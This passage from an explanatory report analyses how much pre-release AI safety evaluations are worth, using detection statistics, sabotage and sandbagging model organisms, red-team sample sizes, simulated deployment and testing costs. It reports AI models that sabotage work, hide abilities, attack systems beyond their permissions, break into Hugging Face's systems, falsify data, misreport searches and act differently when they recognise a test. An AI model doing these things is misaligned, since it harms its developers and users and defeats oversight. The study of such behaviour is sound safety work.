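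Bova and colleagues found it hard to see how published evaluations could supply the detection rates. Evaluators usually report the share of tasks a model completed, or the share of responses that showed some bad behaviour, and neither measures the chance of detecting a danger of a given severity. Several groups have since tried to measure detection directly by running their tests on models whose faults they already know.

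### Models made dangerous on purpose

Researchers have few naturally dangerous models to practise on, so they make some, usually by training an ordinary model to misbehave in a particular way. They call these "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

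*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own pre-release audit on five versions of Claude. Three had been trained to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and two were benign. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating conversations were buried among thousands of others. A developer that dropped the human reviewer to save time would therefore be using a much less sensitive test.

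Five models are too few to estimate these rates precisely. At 95% confidence, catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 37%, and correctly clearing two safe models out of two is compatible with a specificity as low as 22%. Someone who began by thinking every possible rate equally likely would estimate a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%. With those rates, the audit would be worth 13.75 units to the developer in the example. These estimates apply only to saboteurs like the ones tested, which were not trained to conceal what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues list subtler sabotage, deliberate hiding and awareness of being tested as harder cases still to try.

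*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator chatted with each model and then made ten guesses. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned it from examples. Sensitivity therefore depends on how a model became dangerous, which nobody knows for a new model. The collection also cannot be used to estimate specificity, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour.

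False alarms were the main problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during testing, and three harmless models with odd habits. Another team tried to tell them apart. At first it classified one of the five correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing a sandbagger. When it could use more methods, it classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that their ten models, including five from a trial round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

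The most useful finding was that further training on the test's own questions restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to identify sandbaggers. But the score after such training is the better measure of capability, whether or not the model is sandbagging.

*Lessons from building a model organism testbed* identifies a bias that makes artificial cases easier to catch than real ones. Researchers need artificial cases because they cannot find natural ones by watching for bad behaviour, yet they choose artificial cases whose bad behaviour they can see. The organiser of the project it describes doubted that the results would carry over even to the best current models. Taylor and colleagues, however, suggest that models which go wrong by accident may be easier to detect than those in their study, where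 a team deliberately tried to defeat the testers. The bias towards visible cases seems more worrying for a release decision, because it makes a passing result look more reassuring than it is.

### Later incidents and expert judgement

A developer can also compare an evaluation's result with what happens after release. This comparison uses real models and real harms, but developers mostly release models that their tests have cleared. Later incidents can therefore reveal dangers that the tests missed, but they can't show whether the models the tests flagged were really dangerous. A lack of known incidents also doesn't prove that a released model is safe, since harm may have gone unnoticed or other safeguards may have prevented it.

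An incident can still provide a known case for the next test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a test built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Earlier OpenAI models had misbehaved seriously while working on hard cybersecurity problems. The new test checks whether a model that is stuck on such a problem attacks systems it has no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, without the safeguards used in the product, while Astra never did. Sol's result is good evidence that the test can detect this failure, but there is no similar evidence for failures that nobody has seen. OpenAI cautions that Astra's rate of zero on this test does not establish that it would respect every limit elsewhere.

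When there are no more known cases or incidents to draw on, someone has to use judgement. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* treats expert assessment as unavoidable because no existing tool gives a full understanding of a model. An evaluator can combine an expert's opinion with real results by treating the opinion as a number of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert estimates a test's sensitivity at 60% and is about as confident as ten known cases would justify. That opinion counts as six catches and four misses. If the test then caught three out of three real cases, the estimate would rise to nine out of thirteen, or 69%, and with a specificity of 90% the test would be worth 9.7 units. The choice of ten is also a judgement, and probably a generous one, because experts in this field have had few chances to learn whether their earlier estimates were right.

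### What a clean result shows about rare harm

If a model counts as dangerous when it produces harmful output too often, part of the evaluation's error rate can be calculated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that part for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the dangerous model would give no harmful answers 59% of the time (0.999 to the power 520), and the acceptable one 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a result with no harmful answers is 0.77. That result would lower the developer's probability of danger only from 10% to 7.9%, still well above the action threshold of 4.8%. If the benchmark is used to flag any model that gives at least one harmful answer, it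 has a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 77%.

Doctors faced the same problem with side effects that never appeared in small trials. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand described a simple bound for such cases. If *n* independent trials produce no harm, the highest harm rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 5%. This is roughly 3/*n*, so it is known as the rule of three. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. A service that answered a million such prompts a day could still give more than 5,000 harmful answers.

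To find how many clean trials would be enough, Kaur starts from the losses. Let *L* be the loss from a wrongful release divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and *O* the prior odds of danger. A clean result justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is no higher than

τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*).

This is the action threshold in another form. In the running example, *L* is 20 and *O* is 1/9, which gives the same 0.45 as before. If *p* is the harm rate of a dangerous model and *s* that of an acceptable one, the number of clean trials required is

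*n* = ln τ / ln[ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*) ].

In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers a wrongful release a hundred times worse than a delay, so τ is 0.01. The table compares that regulator with the developer in the running example. In each row, the acceptable harm rate is half the dangerous rate.

| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Clean trials needed by the regulator (τ = 0.01) | Clean trials needed by the developer (τ = 0.45) |
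|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 159 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 1,596 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 15,969 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for the regulator at a harm rate of 1% and for the developer at 0.1%, but not enough for either at 0.01%. Even with 100,000 trials, which Kaur takes as a practical limit, a clean result could not halve the odds that the model is dangerous if the harm rate were below about one in 72,000. Evidence about harms that rare would have to come from something other than more prompts.

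The number of clean trials needed also depends on what harm rate counts as acceptable. If an acceptable model never gave a harmful answer and an unacceptable one did so 0.1% of the time, the developer would need about 800 clean trials, half the number in the table.

A single harmful answer can suggest that a model is acceptable or that it is dangerous, depending on the harm rates being compared. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, then over 520 prompts the dangerous model would give about five on average and the acceptable one between two and three, so seeing just one suggests that the model is acceptable. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer suggests that the model is dangerous, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54, and is stronger evidence than a clean result would be that it is acceptable. Evaluators who report only whether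 a model passed or failed leave out the count needed to make these comparisons.

### Whether the trials are independent

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, meaning that one harmless answer doesn't make the next more likely. Test prompts often break this assumption because their writers produce many of them from a few templates. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too, so the extra versions add less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would.

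The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 520 prompts count as about 274, and the regulator needs about 1,740 trials instead of 915. With 25 prompts per family and the same correlation, the regulator needs about 3,110.

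Kaur describes this correction as rough and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families. For the same two cases, that model gives about 1,310 and 1,860 trials. The choice of correction matters, but the increase under either one is small compared with the hundredfold difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.01%.

An evaluator can check for the problem by testing whether failures cluster in particular families more than chance would explain. Outsiders can seldom do this from published results. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which produced a response judged harmful on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only how many prompts led to a harmful response, so readers can't work out what share of all responses were harmful.

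Asking a model the same prompts many times shows how reliably it handles those prompts, but not how it would handle others. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that models with similar scores after three answers per prompt could have quite different failure rates after many more. Broadwater treats repeated answers as independent for convenience, and warns that any correlation between them would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

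The prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use. When Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmark prompts may still resemble what attackers would write. Without some reason to think so, evaluators cannot use a clean benchmark result to put an upper limit on harm in use, however many prompts the benchmark contains.

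### Why the attack success rate is not enough

Skilled testers who adapt their approach to a model's answers can learn far more from each attempt than a fixed list of prompts would reveal. Kaur extends the formula to them by replacing the harm rates with two elicitation rates. One, *q*₁, is the chance that the testers' procedure draws out harm from a dangerous model, and the other, *q*₀, is the chance that it does so from a safe one. After *n* independent attempts without success, the likelihood ratio is

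[ (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀) ] to the power *n*.

If a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. One such failure would lower the developer's probability of danger from 10% to 1.2%. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence, if dangerous models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%. Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them on any real procedure.

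Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that elicit harmful behavior. Even when they measure it on models known to be dangerous, it gives only *q*₁. A procedure that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its failure is no evidence. If those rates were 90% and 85%, five failed attempts together would be weaker evidence than one failure of the procedure in the previous paragraph. In the running example, if the test kept a sensitivity of 80% but flagged 60% of safe models instead of 10%, a clear result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and the test would be worth nothing.

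An attempt here means a whole campaign. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, that is one attempt, and a second attempt would require someone else to start fresh. Counting each prompt as a separate attempt would make a weak result look overwhelming.

Measuring *q*₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how their tests performed on them. The rate for safe models, *q*₀, is harder to measure because evaluators must first establish that a model is safe. If they know only that *q*₀ is below some limit, they can use that limit as its value to get a cautious estimate of how strongly a clean result indicates safety.

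### Forecasts from simulated deployment

A count of zero failures doesn't show how close a model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted behaviour, even when it had not done so. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. By extending this trend, they could forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

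OpenAI researchers have tried to make testing more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, which they could then compare with real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

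The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common 84% of the time, counting only kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material, and on those categories it was right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's predicted about as well overall as the simulation did, and the simulation was better mainly where rates had changed a good deal.

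The simulation's worst error was in predicting how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

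An error like this matters if it changes the decision. A developer that releases models with failure rates up to 100 per 100,000 would have released this one on either figure, but a developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released it by mistake. The method can't yet reliably detect much rarer failures, because one that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of a million.

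OpenAI used the same approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It replayed 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor raised 34 flags for severe misbehaviour by Astra, such as using a password without permission, and 73 for Sol. The monitor found no cases of the worst kind, where an action is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks, assuming the tasks are independent and the monitor catches every case. OpenAI presents these results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, since outside customers will give the model different work.

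### When a model recognises the test

A propensity evaluation misses a dangerous model that behaves well because it recognises the test. If this happened with a quarter of the dangerous models that the test in the running example would otherwise catch, sensitivity would fall from 80% to 60%, and EVSI would fall from 20.5 units to 0.5. Trials on known cases would not reveal this loss if those models were worse than the new model at recognising tests.

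Models often recognise when they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it behaves differently. Some evaluators now measure both. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and how well they could distinguish a test from real use.

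In one case in the Astra system card, the evaluators thought the model's recognition of tests undermined their result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

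A model's recognition that it is being tested can also cause false alarms. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the exercise might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that it is in a simulation, these results are much weaker evidence of danger. The institute did not dismiss them, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before doing something they were not allowed to do.

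Simulated deployment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check only catches awareness that the models wrote down, and OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour.

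## Counting the costs of testing and of waiting

An evaluation can be good at separating dangerous models from safe ones and still not be worth running, because somebody has to pay for it and the developer usually has to hold the model back until the result arrives. The test in the running example is worth 20.5 units before subtracting the costs of testing and waiting, so running it makes sense only if those costs total less than that.

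### What a test costs to run

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. Evaluators often test AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, on a fixed set of tasks called a benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, at $163. Testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs about $800. Longer and harder tasks can cost much more, as figures from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) show:

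| Benchmark | What one run involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that require web searches and other tools | $8–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven AI research tasks, up to 8 hours each | $140–$840 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 data-science competitions, 24 hours each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

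The ranges are wide because models and the software that lets them act vary in price. Spending more does not always reveal more ability. On GAIA, one agent answered 28.5% of questions correctly for $2,828, while another answered 57.6% for $1,686. A large bill therefore does not prove that a developer made a serious effort to find out what its model can do.

One run may be too little evidence. In one test that Hugging Face cites, agents' success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. But running PaperBench eight times would cost more than $75,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even as the price of running models fell.

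These sums are still tiny beside the cost of training a leading model, which Hugging Face puts at $50 million to $100 million. They will seldom determine whether a large developer should run a standard benchmark, but they can prevent a university or a government institute from checking the result.

Building a new test can cost far more than running an old one. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. The new version would require unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and the company would have to bid against governments for them. Twenty such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. If the developer can reuse the test on later models, it should count only part of that cost toward the present decision.

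Specialists' time is often a large expense too. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, or 24 person-months of work. Some of this time never appears in the developer's accounts. METR, a nonprofit, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and computing credit, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A regulator counting everyone's costs should include the evaluators' time.

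Deep access has costs that are harder to estimate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what outside evaluators can learn with what a company risks by letting them in. Evaluators who can only send prompts and read the answers pose little risk, but they may miss dangers that would emerge if they could retrain the model or examine its internal calculations. Evaluators with that deeper access might learn how the company built the model, or even reconstruct parts of it. If access carried a 0.1% chance of a leak that would cause a loss of 1,000 units, it would add 1 unit to the expected cost of the test. The company also needs staff to set up accounts, keep logs and supervise the evaluators.

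Charnock and colleagues suggest that testing a model through prompts alone may be enough for a minor update. They would consider giving evaluators the deepest access when a model is much more capable than earlier ones, or when the decision to deploy it depends on the result. That is sensible, because such access is worth its risks only if the extra evidence could change the decision.

Testing can also do damage. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems on their own during safety testing. A developer planning a test of hacking ability therefore has to pay for a secure place to run it and allow for the chance that the model gets out anyway.

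### A trial with 153 novices

Answering some questions about danger requires tests with people in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a test a "threat simulation" when people work through a large part of a harmful scenario in simulated form, for instance with and without a model's help. The Forum helped fund one such trial, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest and longest of its type.

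The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without teachers on five tasks that mimic the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells and assembling DNA.

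The trial took 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants attended 37 on average, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would be about $450,000. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and two couriers mixed the samples so that the judges could not tell which group they came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without, and because so few people finished, the trial was a weaker test than they had planned. They calculated that, at the success rate seen in the group without models, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks suggested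 a modest benefit, with success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely with the models, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

Suppose the developer in the running example counted a model as dangerous if it doubled a novice's odds, and the trial would wrongly flag 5% of safe models. The trial would clear 64% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, so a clear result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, which is too high to justify release. If "dangerous" meant tripling the odds, the ratio would be 0.28, low enough to change the decision. Whether months of testing could affect the decision therefore depends on how large an effect the developer is worried about.

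The trial's results also came too late to inform the release of the models it tested, which were already in public use when it began. While the trial was under way, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the final session. Hong and colleagues caution that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do.

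A reassuring result like this one goes out of date quickly, because a later model may help where an earlier one did not. A worrying result would probably have lasted longer, since later models would likely help at least as much. The trial is still useful to later developers as evidence that high scores on biology benchmarks can overstate how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

### The cost of holding a model back

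Suppose the test in the running example costs 2 units to run and takes four weeks, during which the developer withholds the model. If the model is safe and later released, each week of delay loses 3 units of benefit. At that rate, all 50 units would be gone in about 17 weeks, which might happen if a successor were ready to replace the model by then. A rival's product could increase the weekly loss.

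The developer should count this loss only in cases where it goes on to release a safe model. The model has a 90% chance of being safe, and the test clears 90% of safe models, so the probability is 81%. The expected cost of delay is

4 weeks × 3 units × 81% = 9.72 units.

EVSI already includes the 50 units lost when a safe model stays restricted because the test wrongly flags it. Adding the loss from the four weeks separately would count part of those 50 units twice.

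The expected net benefit of sampling, or ENBS, is EVSI minus the cost of running the test and the expected cost of waiting for it. For the example, this is

20.5 − 2 − 9.72 = 8.78 units.

The developer should therefore run the test, which would remain worthwhile for a delay of up to about 7.6 weeks. After subtracting the cost of the test itself, 18.5 units remain to cover the delay, and each week uses up 2.43 of them (3 × 81%). Even a perfect test costing 2 units would not be worth waiting for beyond about 16 weeks. The laboratory work alone in the novice trial took eight weeks, so a developer facing these losses would need the trial to be considerably better than the test in the example, or would have to run it without holding the model back.

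The calculation simplifies by assuming that delay doesn't change the harm from a dangerous model. If the test misses a dangerous model, the developer releases it four weeks later and it still causes a loss of 1,000 units. In practice, a later release might leave the model less time to do harm before a successor replaces it, or give others time to prepare. If the harm shrank in proportion to the benefit, by 240 units over the four weeks, the delay would prevent 2% × 240 = 4.8 units of expected harm. The net loss from the delay would then be 4.92 units instead of 9.72.

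Waiting matters more when the developer would otherwise release at once. With a prior of 2%, the test is worth 11.1 units. The chance of releasing a safe model after the test is 88.2%, so the delay costs 10.58 units. Subtracting this and the cost of the test gives an ENBS of −1.48, so a developer with that prior should release the model without testing. Counting both costs narrows the range of priors for which testing is worthwhile from 0.6–18.4% to about 2.2–13.7%.

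The four weeks in the example match the European code of practice, under which at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. They found that outside evaluators had only about a week with two Claude models released in 2025. In that time, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems. Cutting the test in the example to one week would save 7.29 units of delay, and each percentage point of sensitivity is worth 1 unit, so the shorter test is better only if its sensitivity stays above about 72.7%.

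### Testing a model that is already in use

Waiting for a test can allow more harm if the model is already in use. Suppose a developer has just released a model when new evidence puts the probability that it is dangerous at 10%. Suppose also that a dangerous model would do its 1,000 units of harm evenly over the same 17 weeks, or about 60 units a week.

Suspending the model during the test would give the same expected loss as before, 9.72 units. There is an 8% chance that the model is dangerous and the test will flag it. In that case, leaving the model running for the four weeks of the test would do 240 units of avoidable harm, which adds 19.2 units to the expected loss. Leaving it running would also preserve an expected 1.08 units of benefit from cases where the model is safe but the test wrongly flags it. The expected loss would be about 18.1 units higher than with suspension, so the developer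 should suspend the model while it runs the test.

With a prior of 2%, leaving the model in use during the test would cause a loss of about 2.7 units, against 10.6 for suspending it. The test would then be worth running, with an ENBS of about 6.4, although it is not worth running before release. A developer can therefore have good reason to release a model now and keep testing it, provided it can withdraw the model if the test goes badly, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

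Many developers also use a model inside the company before releasing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Internal use recovers some of the benefit lost by withholding a model from the public, but it exposes the company to whatever the model does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives as examples a misaligned model running without authorisation inside the company or trying to corrupt its successor.

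Suppose internal use provides 1 unit of benefit a week if the model is safe. With a 90% chance that it is safe, four weeks of internal use have an expected benefit of 3.6 units. The expected harm would outweigh this if a dangerous model did more than 9 units of harm a week inside the company. A developer that tests only before public release never makes this comparison, and may already have taken the larger risk before testing starts.

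### Making tests cheaper and faster

Only the time that a test adds before release counts as delay, so the expected cost of delay is lower if the test runs while the developer is doing other work on the model. If three of the four weeks overlapped with other work, this cost would fall to 2.43 units and ENBS would rise to 16.07. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups have tested early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. But the model may change before release, so the developer may need to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

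Automation can reduce computing and staff time. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and reports that fewer than 20% of the items on some widely used benchmarks give nearly the same result as the full set. Hugging Face puts the savings at a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agent tests, compared with 100 to 200 for simpler tests. *EarlyEval* (2026) tries to save more by predicting how an agent's attempt will end before it finishes. These methods are less suitable for finding rare dangerous failures, because they mostly aim to reproduce average scores or rankings, which such failures would hardly affect.

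Some methods use less computing but take longer. An adaptive test chooses each question based on earlier answers, so evaluators cannot run all the questions at once. In the running example, halving the cost of the test would save 1 unit, but three extra days would cancel the saving. Paying more for a faster result will often be better. Automated tests may still need a person at the end, as Anthropic's sabotage audit did.

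Standing access for outside evaluators saves the time that companies would otherwise spend arranging each evaluation. If contracts, security checks and learning the company's systems took one of the four weeks in the example, standing access would save 2.43 units on every later test. Evaluators could also begin before the final model was ready.

Two large developers announced such arrangements in late 2026. Under an agreement Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will have a team at OpenAI for four months. Another,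 Transluce, will stay for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Short pilots achieve only part of the saving, because evaluators who leave after six weeks have to make new arrangements for the next model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. It also argues that evaluators working inside a company can have deeper access under stronger security controls.

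The evaluators' actual level of access is in dispute. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Another weakness is that the work is voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side". An evaluator who fears losing access may be slower to report a problem, and a quick, cheap test is not worth the savings if that fear makes it less likely to flag a dangerous model.

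### Mistakes in counting the costs

Delay is the easiest cost to overlook because it doesn't appear on an invoice. With a prior of 10%, a developer that counted only the 2 units for running the test would estimate the test's net benefit at 18.5 units instead of 8.78, but would still make the right decision. With a prior of 2%, it would expect to gain 9.1 units by holding the model back for the test, but would actually lose about 1.5.

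A developer eager to launch may make the opposite mistake and count benefits that users would not lose during the delay. Suppose the new model would provide 10 units of benefit a week, but users could get 7 from the model they already have. The delay loses only the other 3. If the developer counted all 10, a four-week delay would appear to lose 32.4 units, and the developer would reject a worthwhile test. Sales that customers only postpone are not lost either.

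Money already spent on a test is no reason to finish it. Suppose the developer has paid the 2 units and started the test, then learns that the result will take ten weeks instead of four. By then a safe model would have only 20 units of benefit left, too little to justify release even after a clear result. The developer should abandon the test, since its result can no longer change the decision.

If the result would take eight weeks, 26 units of benefit would be left. Finishing the test would be worth 81% × 26 − 2% × 1,000, or about 1.1 units, so the developer should carry on. If the developer had known beforehand that the test would take eight weeks, it should not have started, because the 2 units for running the test would have outweighed the gain. Once those units are spent, they no longer affect the decision.

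## Choosing the next evaluation and deciding when to stop

A developer usually has several evaluations to choose from. The best one to run next has the highest expected net benefit, and it is often not the most informative. Suppose the developer in the running example, with a prior of 10%, has three options. The first is the four-week test. The second is a thorough evaluation with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, which takes eight weeks and costs 5 units to run. The third is a screen made up of easy tasks, which takes one week and costs 0.5 units to run. The screen flags 98% of dangerous models, because nearly all of them can do easy tasks, but it clears only 40% of safe models, because many of those can do the tasks too.

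| Plan | EVSI | Cost of running and waiting | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-week test | 20.5 | 11.7 | 8.8 |
| Thorough evaluation | 37.8 | 25.5 | 12.2 |
| Screen | 16.0 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| Screen, then the thorough evaluation after a flag | 36.8 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The screen has the lowest EVSI, but it is worth more than either longer test after subtracting costs, because a safe model that passes it can be released after one week. Running the screen first, and the thorough evaluation only if the screen flags the model, is better still. Of 1,000 models like this one, the developer could release 362 after a week, two of them dangerous, and would test the other 638 further. This plan keeps nearly all of the thorough evaluation's value at about three-quarters of the cost.

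The best choice can change as results come in. If the screen flags the model, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 15.4%. Running the four-week test would then gain 7.4 units but lose 11.1, so the developer should skip it and run the thorough evaluation, which still has a net benefit of about 8.

An EVSI applies only to the test and decision it was calculated for, so a cheaper substitute needs its own estimate. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) shows this with invented business cases. In one, a company considers a $200,000 live pilot. Perfect information would be worth only $88,629, so the pilot fails the first check. In any case, the risk rules allow only a $15,000 trial in "shadow mode", where the system runs without affecting real customers. This trial would not measure the business value, so its EVSI for the funding decision is zero, and the live pilot's EVSI of $86,105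 cannot be used to justify it. The trial might inform a later decision about risk, but the paper does not estimate what that would be worth.

Some evaluations help developers fix a model but don't affect whether it should be released. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a test that finds a coding agent's weakness at one debugging task. Developers can fix the weakness without treating it as a reason to hold back the model. Such a test is worth running only if somebody has time to make the fix. In the deployment that *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes, evaluators delivered findings every two weeks, but engineers changed the product only three times. More evaluation would probably have lengthened the list of known faults without getting any of them fixed sooner, although engineers may have been saving up their changes for a few large updates.

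### Proportionality under the EU AI Act

A regulator faces the same choice when it decides which evaluations to require. EU law obliges it to act proportionately, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes what that could mean for tests under the AI Act. The article, published in *Science*, came out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of its authors work.

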